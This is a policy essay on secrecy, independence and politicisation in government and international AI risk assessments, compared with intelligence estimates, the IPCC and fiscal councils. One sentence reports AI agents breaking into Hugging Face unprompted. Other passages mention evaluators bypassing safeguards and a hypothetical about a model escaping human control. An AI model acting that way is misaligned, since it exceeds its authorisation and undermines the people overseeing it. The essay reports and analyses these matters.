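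The memorandum never mentions CAISI. The Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times said CAISI was left out of a section on AI threats, but the memorandum has no section with that heading. The omission is less damning than it sounds, because the memorandum mostly concerns AI that soldiers and spies will use themselves. But it also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject, which had made CAISI's predecessor the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. CAISI's omission from the executive order is harder to explain. Daniel Remler, in notes on the order published by the think tank CNAS (2026), called it "a mystery" that CAISI was not at least a co-leader of the tests, given its experience.

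Under the memorandum, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until early October to send standard test methods to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who review them before any publication. Jay Clayton is now both Director of National Intelligence and national cyber director, so he will be reviewing his own submission if the agencies send revised methods.

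There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, as even Hickok partly accepts, because adversaries could learn from them and developers could train on them. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early knowledge of a model's hacking skills could help the government's own attacks and defenses, which it would want to keep private anyway. Companies may also reveal more to testers who have promised confidentiality. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models on federal computers could attract hackers.

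The Congressional Research Service also points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. CAISI published its results by choice, so the public had no right to the openness it lost in June.

The Brennan Center objects more to the people who will be using classification than to classification itself. Its *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has weakened and politicized the agencies that are supposed to run the tests. The center also asks who has the final say if the 30-day review ends while the testers and the developer still disagree about a flaw. The center's Amos Toh told the Associated Press, in a story carried by La Nación, that such decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

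This objection applies most strongly to the secrecy of the voluntary framework, the rules under which companies submit their models. The White House finished the framework by early August and has kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), and Democrats were still asking in October (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

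Allies and companies would learn a lot from knowing how long a review lasts, who can appeal and what happens when time runs out, while a hacker would learn little. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments, which AISI would need to know after the dispute over Mythos 5.1. Secret rules also leave room for favoritism. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. The center, a left-leaning think tank, has no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangement it would be hard for anyone to find out.

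### Public threat assessments in Britain

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draws on secret intelligence but publishes some of its conclusions about AI. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and in May 2025 it published a second assessment covering the period to 2027.

Both assessments use the British government's standard scale of probability words, on which "almost certain" means at least 95 percent, "likely" means about 55 to 75 percent, and "unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent. The British range for "likely" is slightly narrower than the American one of 55 to 80 percent, so the two countries should say which scale they are using when they publish a joint assessment.

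The scale lets readers check the NCSC's forecasts. In 2025 the NCSC judged that advanced cyberattacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027. OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. People can argue about whether that attack was advanced enough to count. Even if it was, one such event doesn't make the forecast a bad one, because "unlikely" means a probability of 25 to 35 percent, and events with that probability should happen about three times in ten. But readers could reasonably lose confidence in the NCSC if half of the things it called unlikely came true.

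Britain's record is worse when an assessment is awkward for ministers. In January 2026 the government published a national security assessment of the risk that damaged ecosystems, such as rainforests and coral reefs, would collapse and disrupt food supplies. Press reports said Downing Street had held it back the previous autumn, and it came out only after the campaign group Green Alliance made a freedom of information request. The published text was reportedly shortened from a version that went further on migration and conflict.

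Ministers may have had security reasons for some of the cuts. But readers can't use a probability scale to find out what has been removed, and they couldn't judge the cuts from the public text. Like AISI, the authors depended on the government's willingness to publish.

### Keeping the two versions consistent

The most useful rule would probably require the same authors to write both versions at the same time, and to produce the public key judgments only by deleting words from the classified ones. They would also have to keep every probability word and statement of confidence. Under this rule, nobody could have added the phrase about the US homeland in 2002. Common authorship isn't enough without the rule on wording, because the National Intelligence Council was responsible for both Iraq documents.

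Even when a public assessment uses the same sentences as the secret one, it can mislead readers who lack the background. In December 2007 the US government released the key judgments of an estimate on Iran, which began by saying that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. A footnote explained that "program" excluded Iran's declared civilian uranium enrichment, which was continuing. Officials already knew that, but many newspaper readers did not. Authors who expect to publish their judgments should write them for both audiences from the start.

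Dissents need to appear in both the classified and public versions of an assessment, with the name of the agency that holds them. The public version of the 2016 assessment of Russian interference did this well, reporting that the NSA had lower confidence in one judgment than the CIA and FBI. It also stated that its conclusions were identical to those in the classified version, but it did not disclose that the classified version had a summary of the Steele dossier attached. Public versions should therefore state what kinds of material they leave out, such as intelligence reports, test methods or whole annexes. However, if agencies know that dissents will be published, they may press their analysts harder to agree.

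Legislators with access to secrets can compare the secret and public versions, but only if they read them. In 2002 members of Congress could read the full estimate on Iraq in a secure room before they voted, but reportedly only a handful of senators did. Legislators who find a discrepancy may be unable to describe it in public. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee needs the prime minister's agreement to publish. It sent him its report on Russia in October 2019, and the public didn't see it until July 2020, after a general election.

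US law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but it is unclear whether that covers a test of an American company's model, especially one run by the Treasury. Congress could settle this by requiring that the committees receive both versions of every assessment within a fixed number of days. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the committees may soon be more willing to ask for them.

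Outside reviewers would bring technical skills that most legislators lack. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations don't have the security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). One proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would avoid this problem by using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff. They would test each model against the secret benchmark and report it as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision. The proposed first-year budget is $30 million to $75 million.

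These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, but the Defense Department would be paying for their work, and it wants to use the models. Their reports would also be classified, so the public would gain nothing directly. It would help if the reviewers published one signed sentence stating whether the public version fairly represents the classified one. If they refused to sign, the public would know that something was wrong without learning any secrets.

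A classified assessment needs a set date for review and possible release. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials who can't identify an earlier date normally choose ten years, which is far too long for AI. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 can catch up with a leading model in about six months, and outsiders can then test much of what a secret report on general abilities describes. A review every six months would suit AI better, but officials could defeat it by renewing the secrecy automatically, so they should have to give a cleared reviewer a new reason each time.

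### A hypothetical finding about biological misuse

The classified process in Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking, so evaluators who find a biological danger have no equivalent way to report it. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would extend mandatory NSA reviews to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, but it wouldn't solve the problem of writing the public version of an assessment.

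Suppose evaluators give 40 untrained people an unreleased model and another 40 only ordinary search tools. Each person attempts a harmless task that stands in for one part of making a biological weapon. Twelve people succeed with the model and six without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 33 points, so the model may have made no difference. The evaluators conclude with low confidence that the model probably helps. Scientists at one agency disagree because they think the task was much easier than the real work.

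An official who wanted to alarm people could announce that the model "doubled" novices' success. One who wanted to reassure them could announce that the test found "no statistically significant" help. Both statements are true, and a press office could defend either of them. The evaluators can prevent this by putting the same core information in both versions:

| Kind of information | Classified version | Public version |
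|---|---|---|
| Main judgment, with its probability and confidence | Yes | Yes, in the same words |
| Group sizes, results and margin of error | Yes | Yes |
| The dissent and the agency that holds it | Yes, with technical reasons | Yes, with the reason in general terms |
| What the task was and which steps the model helped with | Yes | No |
| How the evaluators got past the safeguards | Yes | No, only whether the developer has fixed the weakness |
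| Intelligence about groups that might misuse the model | Yes | No, only whether the judgment relies on any |
| Name of the model | Yes | Yes, once the developer has had time to respond |

The last row is a matter of judgment. Naming the model lets hospitals, customers and legislators act, but it also helps attackers choose which one to try. Waiting until the developer has strengthened the safeguards removes much of that danger, except for open-weight models, where the government has to weigh the benefit of warning people against the risk of helping attackers.

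Declassification dates also work differently for AI risk assessments. A report on a software flaw becomes much safer to publish once people have installed the fix, but instructions for making a pathogen can stay dangerous for decades. The government could therefore keep the technical details secret indefinitely and still review the intelligence sections for release every six months. The main judgment, the numbers and the dissent would have been public from the start.

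## International scientific reports on AI risk

Scientists who work only from published research need neither a security clearance nor a company's permission, so a government can't stop them by withholding access. It can still influence their report by helping to choose the authors, limiting the scope, commenting on drafts or approving the summary, which is the only part most ministers will read. The table compares the two main international reports on AI with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988.

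| Step | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing authors | The chair appoints them | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | Governments and other organizations nominate; a scientific bureau selects |
| Setting the scope | The chair decides | A General Assembly resolution sets limits; the panel chooses topics within them | Governments approve an outline |
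| Reviewing drafts | Government nominees, outside experts, companies and civil society groups comment | Governments have no formal role | Experts and governments comment |
| Approving the summary | The chair decides | Panel members reach a broad consensus | Governments approve it line by line |

Governments also influence these reports by deciding what their own testers publish. The halt to CAISI's assessments in June 2026, for example, also deprived foreign panels of evidence about American models.

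### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit wanted a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, to lead the report. The report's second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) came out on February 3, 2026.

The chair has far more power over the text than any government. The procedures for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give him the final say on the scope, writers and wording. Each participating government nominates one member of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Australia chose a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Nominees who still disagree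 with a near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, so a government can record its objection to a finding but can't delete it.

This protects the text from ministers better than from the chair's own opinions. Bengio has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He also co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members are senior advisers to his report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than if entirely different people had produced them. But his contributors include people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and they have argued together that people should treat AI as a normal technology.

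Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies reviewed drafts. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments along with the authors' answers. Bengio's team names its reviewers but doesn't appear to publish the changes they requested, so outsiders can't tell whether a company persuaded the team to soften a sentence about its products.

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the first. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio said the change followed extensive consultation and would help the report complement the UN panel's work. AISI, which dropped bias from its own mandate in 2025, provides part of the secretariat, but nobody has reported that Britain asked for the narrower scope.

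The rest of the secretariat comes from Mila, a Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) has promised to keep providing a secretariat until countries agree on a long-term home for it, but doesn't appear to have published a separate budget for the secretariat. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat advises on the choice of writers and coordinates edits after the nominees have commented, which gives civil servants some opportunity to influence the text. Britain could also stop paying for the secretariat after an edition it disliked, although it would have to explain that to the other governments.

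### The missing American nominee

Bengio and colleagues say their advisory panel has nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". The list has 29 countries, including China, plus the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN. It doesn't include the United States, whose Commerce Department had supported the 2025 edition.

Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond when a reporter asked why. American officials may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international projects. The country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

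Supporting the report commits a government to very little, because the report carries a disclaimer that its text doesn't necessarily represent any government's views. The report therefore lost some prestige when the United States withdrew, but its content didn't have to change. If the procedure had required American approval, Bengio might have had to choose between changing the text and not publishing it.

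### How governments set up the UN panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on August 26, 2025. The United States could have forced a vote but chose not to, although it did force one on another resolution the same day, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

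The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and limits the panel to non-military AI. Governments tightened this limit during the negotiations. The June draft (United Nations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, 2025) said only that the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain, while the July draft also limited the panel's activities to that domain. The panel can therefore discuss criminals' use of a model to break into a power company, but not an army's use of the same model for the same purpose.

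More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people for three-year terms. No more than two could have the same nationality or employer. The rules excluded UN employees but allowed employees of AI companies, whom the EU's scientific panel excludes.

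On February 12, 2026, nine days after Bengio's report came out, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She also objected to the influence of authoritarian governments and to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The last complaint has some basis, because the UN has published its selection criteria but not how its reviewers narrowed 2,600 names to 40.

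Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. It had to abstain on the whole list because the General Assembly voted on all 40 people together, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The single vote kept governments from examining one doubtful appointment separately, but it also kept them from removing individual scientists whose views they disliked. The panel has two American members despite Washington's vote.

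Governments still have some power over the panel's future. The resolution requires the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invites voluntary donations. It also provides for a review in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when the Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The members' terms do not end until February 2029, so members who want the panel to survive have a reason to avoid offending the governments that will vote on it.

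### The UN panel's first report

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on July 1, after the panel first met on March 3. It warns that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The panel "exercised full discretion" over the content, and its members declared "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, probably meaning that the agreement was not unanimous.

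Guterres used the launch to urge governments to agree on common rules without delay. The panel itself is not allowed to prescribe policy, and readers of the news coverage could easily have confused his appeal with its findings.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had not shown it was independent. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but didn't publish the amounts or any conditions. Members have to disclose their interests to the UN, but unlike the EU's panel, the UN panel hadn't published these declarations. Tucker and colleagues also wanted to know how the panel settles disagreements. On the day the members were appointed, almost five months earlier, Britain had asked them to agree on such procedures and publish them.

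These are fair requests, and the critics said they had found no evidence of capture. Their claim that it is unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports is less persuasive, because the resolution doesn't give governments a right to approve the text, and the United Nations states that the findings aren't subject to its review or approval. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that first recommended such a panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea itself.

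The critics also objected that the panel warned about developers assessing their own models but relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Their example was the estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. AISI, a government body, has found a similar rate for hacking tasks, which makes that estimate more credible. Governments keep many of their own results private, which makes the broader objection harder to answer.

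### Line-by-line approval

The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people have often compared the UN's AI panel to the IPCC. The two have very different procedures. Government delegates must reach a consensus on each sentence of the IPCC's summary for policymakers. The scientists who wrote it attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. A government can therefore delete a true statement much more easily than it can insert a false one.

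In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a volume on reducing emissions. The scientists' draft had figures that grouped countries by income and showed how quickly emissions had grown in upper-middle-income countries, including China. Several developing countries objected. The 1992 climate treaty divides countries into developed and developing, and the new grouping could have strengthened demands for middle-income countries to do more under what became the Paris Agreement. The delegates removed the figures from the summary, though similar information stayed in the longer technical documents.

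That July, scientists who had worked on the volume disagreed in the journal *Science* about the deletion. David Victor and two colleagues saw it as a loss and wanted researchers to develop better ways of grouping countries. Navroz Dubash and two others argued that no way of presenting such data is politically neutral, so the volume's authors should have thought earlier about how governments would use it. Ottmar Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who had helped lead the work, compared scientists to mapmakers and governments to navigators.

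Dubash had a good point, since grouping countries by income directs attention to different culprits than grouping them by, for example, total past emissions. But the governments could have asked to add a second grouping. Removing the figures because they might affect a negotiation fits the definition of politicization, even though nobody changed a number. The removal did less damage than the editing of the 2002 white paper on Iraq, because anyone could read the underlying report.

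Governments cut more than the income figures. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that governments had cut almost 75 percent of the text in his part of the summary. He said the delegates would accept only text that made no government uncomfortable.

If every government has a veto, they can together remove a lot of text even if each one is reasonable. Suppose 100 governments each have an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to a sentence. The chance that none objects is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Governments usually object in groups, so the real chance of no objection would be higher, but a sentence that matters to a negotiation will attract more objections than an ordinary one.

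The UN panel's first report includes statements that governments would likely want to remove. For example, it estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Under the IPCC's procedure, either government could have blocked that sentence.

### Do scientific panels understate danger?

Scientists may be too cautious even without pressure from governments. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including the historian Naomi Oreskes, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a dull one. Accusations of alarmism may add to their caution.

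Sea level is one of the study's main examples. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. The range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and Antarctica would flow faster, because scientists couldn't yet model this well. The next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate of that effect and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimeters for roughly the same period.

The study has several weaknesses. It covers a few well-known cases, some already known to have turned out worse than expected, rather than every IPCC prediction. The IPCC has also erred in the other direction. Its 2007 report included a claim, later withdrawn, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. And the omission of faster ice flow might simply reflect a lack of evidence, since the IPCC openly acknowledged it.

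The findings may not apply to AI either. Climate scientists faced organized attacks from people who denied the problem, whereas AI researchers face both critics who deny the risks and critics who accuse them of ignoring catastrophe. Some AI researchers have become famous through dramatic warnings, which gives others a reason to imitate them.

There is nevertheless some evidence of deliberate caution at the UN. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that it had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule would also keep out a claim that AI is safe without that consensus, so it doesn't automatically favor reassurance. It leads to understatement when readers assume that a danger the panel hasn't mentioned doesn't exist.

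Suppose 25 of the panel's 40 members think a model could escape human control within two years, and 15 think it almost certainly couldn't. A consensus report would omit the subject or describe it vaguely. Ministers would learn much more from a sentence giving the numbers on each side and the main reason for the disagreement. Tucker and colleagues recommended something similar, along with standard terms for uncertainty. The panel would have to define these terms, because the IPCC's "likely" means at least 66 percent, which matches neither the American nor the British scale for intelligence assessments.

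### Does independence cost influence?

The best argument for letting governments approve a text is that they can't easily reject it afterward. A minister whose own delegates accepted every sentence will look foolish if she calls the conclusions a hoax. An independent panel can write what it likes, but governments can ignore its report. Bengio's report has this problem with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

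The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise to win political support, in which an advisory council would approve the final version of the AI panel's report and could amend its wording by a two-thirds majority. This would have prevented any single country from vetoing a sentence, but because a large majority could have rewritten one, the scientists would have needed the right to refuse changes that contradicted their evidence. The General Assembly did not adopt the idea.

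Approval also binds governments less than the argument suggests. In October 2018 the United States and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming. At the UN climate conference two months later, they joined Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the same report. The United States had stated that accepting it did not mean endorsing its findings. Approval probably made the report harder to dismiss in the negotiations, but some governments still tried to dismiss it.

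Scientists can also have influence without giving governments control of the text, when governments have a duty to consider the evidence. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, expert panels regularly assess the science. Governments don't approve the scientific summaries line by line, yet they have repeatedly tightened the treaty's limits after reading them. The treaty requires governments to review those limits at least every four years on the basis of current scientific and technical information, so they have to discuss the experts' findings even when they dislike them. Ozone was an easier problem than AI, though, because only a few companies made most of the chemicals and they could develop substitutes.

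The UN's AI panel has only part of this arrangement. It presents its report at an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, but the resolution doesn't require governments to respond. The meeting also had to compete for attention. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the G7 brought AI executives to its leaders' meeting within the same six weeks or so.

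### How quickly the findings go out of date

An IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years. The approval meeting takes only about a week, but governments also spend weeks reading and commenting on drafts. This pace works for climate science because the basic facts change slowly, but in AI a carefully prepared figure can become misleading within a few months.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. This at least threefold increase is broadly consistent with the UN panel's estimate of a doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, a six-month delay for government review would have made the half-hour figure too low by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 at publication, and a one-year delay would have made it too low by a factor of 3.3 to 8.

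While AI keeps improving, out-of-date figures understate the risks. A government that wanted to play them down could delay the report by asking for another round of comments, without deleting any figures. Authors can reduce the problem by dating every measurement and stating how fast it has been changing.

They can also publish more often than they could if government delegates had to approve each document line by line. Bengio's team released two updates between the first and second editions of its report. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*, the UN panel plans short briefs on fast-moving subjects before its next annual report, which is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

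For AI, the limited commitment that approval brings probably does not justify the loss of content and time. Governments could instead promise to answer each annual report in writing within a fixed period, stating which findings they reject and why. The General Assembly could add that promise to the panel's terms when it reviews them, although the United States might refuse to take part.

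## Fiscal councils and central banks as models

A government that promised to answer every scientific report on AI would slightly limit its own freedom. Many governments have accepted much tighter limits in economic policy, letting fiscal councils make or check budget forecasts and central banks set interest rates without asking ministers. Economists have had decades to study the results.

### Why governments bind themselves

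A finance minister who wants to cut taxes can find savings to pay for the cut or assume that the economy will grow faster. The second is easier because nobody can refute the assumption for a year or more.

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments expected healthier budgets than they got. The gap was 0.2 percent of GDP for forecasts one year ahead, 0.8 percent at two years and 1.5 percent at three, according to the NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011). For the United States, the gap at three years was about 3 percent, according to a passage the Mercatus Center quotes.

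These averages don't prove that politics was the cause, because the 2008 financial crisis surprised private forecasters too. The forecasts of euro countries are stronger evidence. EU rules limited these countries' deficits to 3 percent of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most of those that broke the limit forecast every year, until the crisis of 2010, that they would soon be back under it. Private forecasters, who had no reason to care about the limit, did not do the same.

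Central banks address a different temptation, which is to cut interest rates before an election. Lower rates can create jobs within months, while the resulting inflation takes longer to appear. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why this tends to fail. Once firms and workers expect the cuts, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. A leader who gives up control of interest rates can therefore end up better off.

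A minister who controls AI assessments has a similar problem. If people know she could have deleted an alarming finding, they have little reason to believe a reassuring one.

### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Until 2010 the Treasury made Britain's official forecasts, and the chancellor, who heads it, had the final say. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) took over that year, and the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gave it a legal basis.

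The act requires the OBR to report on whether the public finances are sustainable. It must publish at least two forecasts a year, judge whether the government is likely to meet its own targets, and assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts. The OBR has "complete discretion" over how it does this work, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. It cannot examine policies other than the government's, which keeps it out of arguments about what the government should do instead. It has a right to any government information it reasonably needs.

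The chancellor appoints the chair and the two other members responsible for the forecasts, for terms of up to five years. The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons can veto their appointment or dismissal. A chancellor who wanted to dismiss them over a forecast would therefore have to persuade a committee that includes MPs from other parties.

The 2011 act left a gap, because the chancellor decided when to ask for a forecast. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng announced about £45 billion of tax cuts, nearly 2 percent of GDP, without one, although the OBR had offered to prepare it. The government's borrowing costs jumped, the Bank of England had to buy bonds to protect pension funds, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 closed the gap by requiring the OBR to produce a report if a government announces measures worth at least 1 percent of GDP without requesting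 a forecast, unless the measures are a temporary response to an emergency.

Independence has not made the OBR's forecasts accurate. For years it overestimated British productivity growth, and it had to lower its estimate substantially in November 2017 and again in November 2025. But it published its errors each time, so critics could use its own figures against it. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 over how his office had handled its budget forecast, not over what the forecast said. He took responsibility for a serious mistake, the accidental release of the forecast online before the chancellor's speech.

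### The US Congressional Budget Office

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend money lawmakers had approved. The office forecasts the federal budget and estimates what bills would cost, but doesn't recommend policies. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for a four-year term, and either chamber can remove the director by a vote.

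The president can't dismiss the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) or edit its reports, so the pressure comes from legislators whose bills look expensive. In 2017 the CBO estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 23 million more people without insurance. Some House Republicans then tried to abolish its budget analysis division, which had 89 staff, but the House rejected the proposal by a wide margin. The office has probably survived partly because each party spends time out of power and needs someone to check the other's figures.

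Legislators can also get a more favorable estimate by changing the baseline. In 2025 the CBO estimated that the Senate's version of President Trump's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline that assumed existing tax cuts would continue, although they were due to expire under the law. Measured against that baseline, the same bill saved about $0.5 trillion. The CBO published both figures, so readers could see that the assumption accounted for the $3.8 trillion difference. A legislature could change the baseline for AI assessments by telling evaluators to report only how much more dangerous a model is than the one before it. After ten small increases, a model could be very dangerous even though no single report had seemed alarming.

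### Chile's expert panels

Chile's finance ministry makes the forecast but takes two important inputs from outside experts. Copper provides much of the government's revenue, and a high copper price can lead a finance minister to overestimate how much the country can afford to spend. Under a rule adopted around 2000, the government bases its spending on what it would collect if copper sold at its long-run price and the economy were growing at its normal rate. One panel of experts estimates the long-run copper price, and another supplies projections used to work out the economy's trend.

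For copper, the ministry discards the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. Suppose five experts submit prices of $3.00, $3.20, $3.30, $3.40 and $4.60 a pound. The plain average is $3.50, but the ministry would use $3.30. An expert who submits a very high figure to please the minister therefore has little effect on the result.

Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts had not been too optimistic, even in booms. The government ran surpluses from 2002 to 2007, so it could afford to spend more when the crisis came. But the panels don't protect the rest of the forecast. In 2024 Chile missed its budget target by a wide margin, largely because the ministry had expected too much revenue.

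### Do fiscal councils work?

Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, found that among euro countries whose deficits had broken the 3 percent limit, budget forecasts were less optimistic where an independent institution produced them. Using International Monetary Fund data on fiscal councils, Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found in 2018 that EU countries with a council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and to comply better with their budget rules.

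Neither study can fully separate the effect of a council from the effect of the kind of country that sets one up. A government that already wants honest budgets is more likely both to create a council and to forecast carefully. Debrun and Tidiane Kinda found in 2014 that having a council mattered less than its design. Budget results were better where councils were independent of politicians, assessed forecasts in public and took an active part in public debate. This makes it more likely that councils help, although careful governments may also design better councils.

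### Central banks and inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known comparison of central banks in 1993. They ranked the central banks of 16 rich countries by independence and compared inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which were near the bottom of the ranking. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment.

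Sixteen countries is a small sample, and something else could explain both central bank independence and low inflation. German voters remembered the ruinous inflation of 1923, so they might have punished a government that let prices rise even without an independent central bank. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other financial firms, which dislike inflation, were the real cause of both.

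Newer indices allow a better test because they score each country's central bank law year by year, so economists can compare the same country before and after a reform. Davide Romelli's index covers 155 countries and goes back as far as 1923. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez used another index to study 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, and found that greater independence was associated with lower inflation. Even in these comparisons, other policies may explain part of the change in inflation, because a government that makes its central bank independent after a crisis often cuts spending at the same time.

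A law can also promise independence that nobody respects. In 1992, Alex Cukierman and colleagues therefore measured independence by how often central bank governors changed. Developing countries with frequent changes tended to have high inflation, while the wording of the law had little relation to inflation. CAISI would score poorly on this measure because its leadership has changed repeatedly since early 2025.

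*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) studies one country instead of comparing several. Drechsel went through US presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 personal contacts with officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Nixon had 160 and Clinton six. A contact need not involve pressure, since a president might call for advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore relied on one well-documented episode. Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election, and he met the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Drechsel assumed that political pressure was the main cause of that spike and used this assumption in a statistical model to estimate how such pressure affects the economy.

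In his model, ten extra contacts in a quarter leave prices about 4 percent higher after several years, with no clear gain in output or employment. Six months of pressure at half Nixon's level raises prices by about 7 percent over a decade, or roughly 0.7 points of extra inflation a year. The two results are consistent, since half of Nixon's 17 contacts a quarter comes to 17 over two quarters, and 1.7 times 4 percent is 6.8 percent.

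The estimate is less certain than it sounds. Drechsel defines pressure partly as something that lowers interest rates and raises prices, so he assumes that prices initially rise and estimates only by how much and for how long. Most of the pressure he detects comes from the 1960s and 1970s. *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gave a figure above 8 percent. But he got similar results when he added President Johnson's pressure on the Fed as a second episode.

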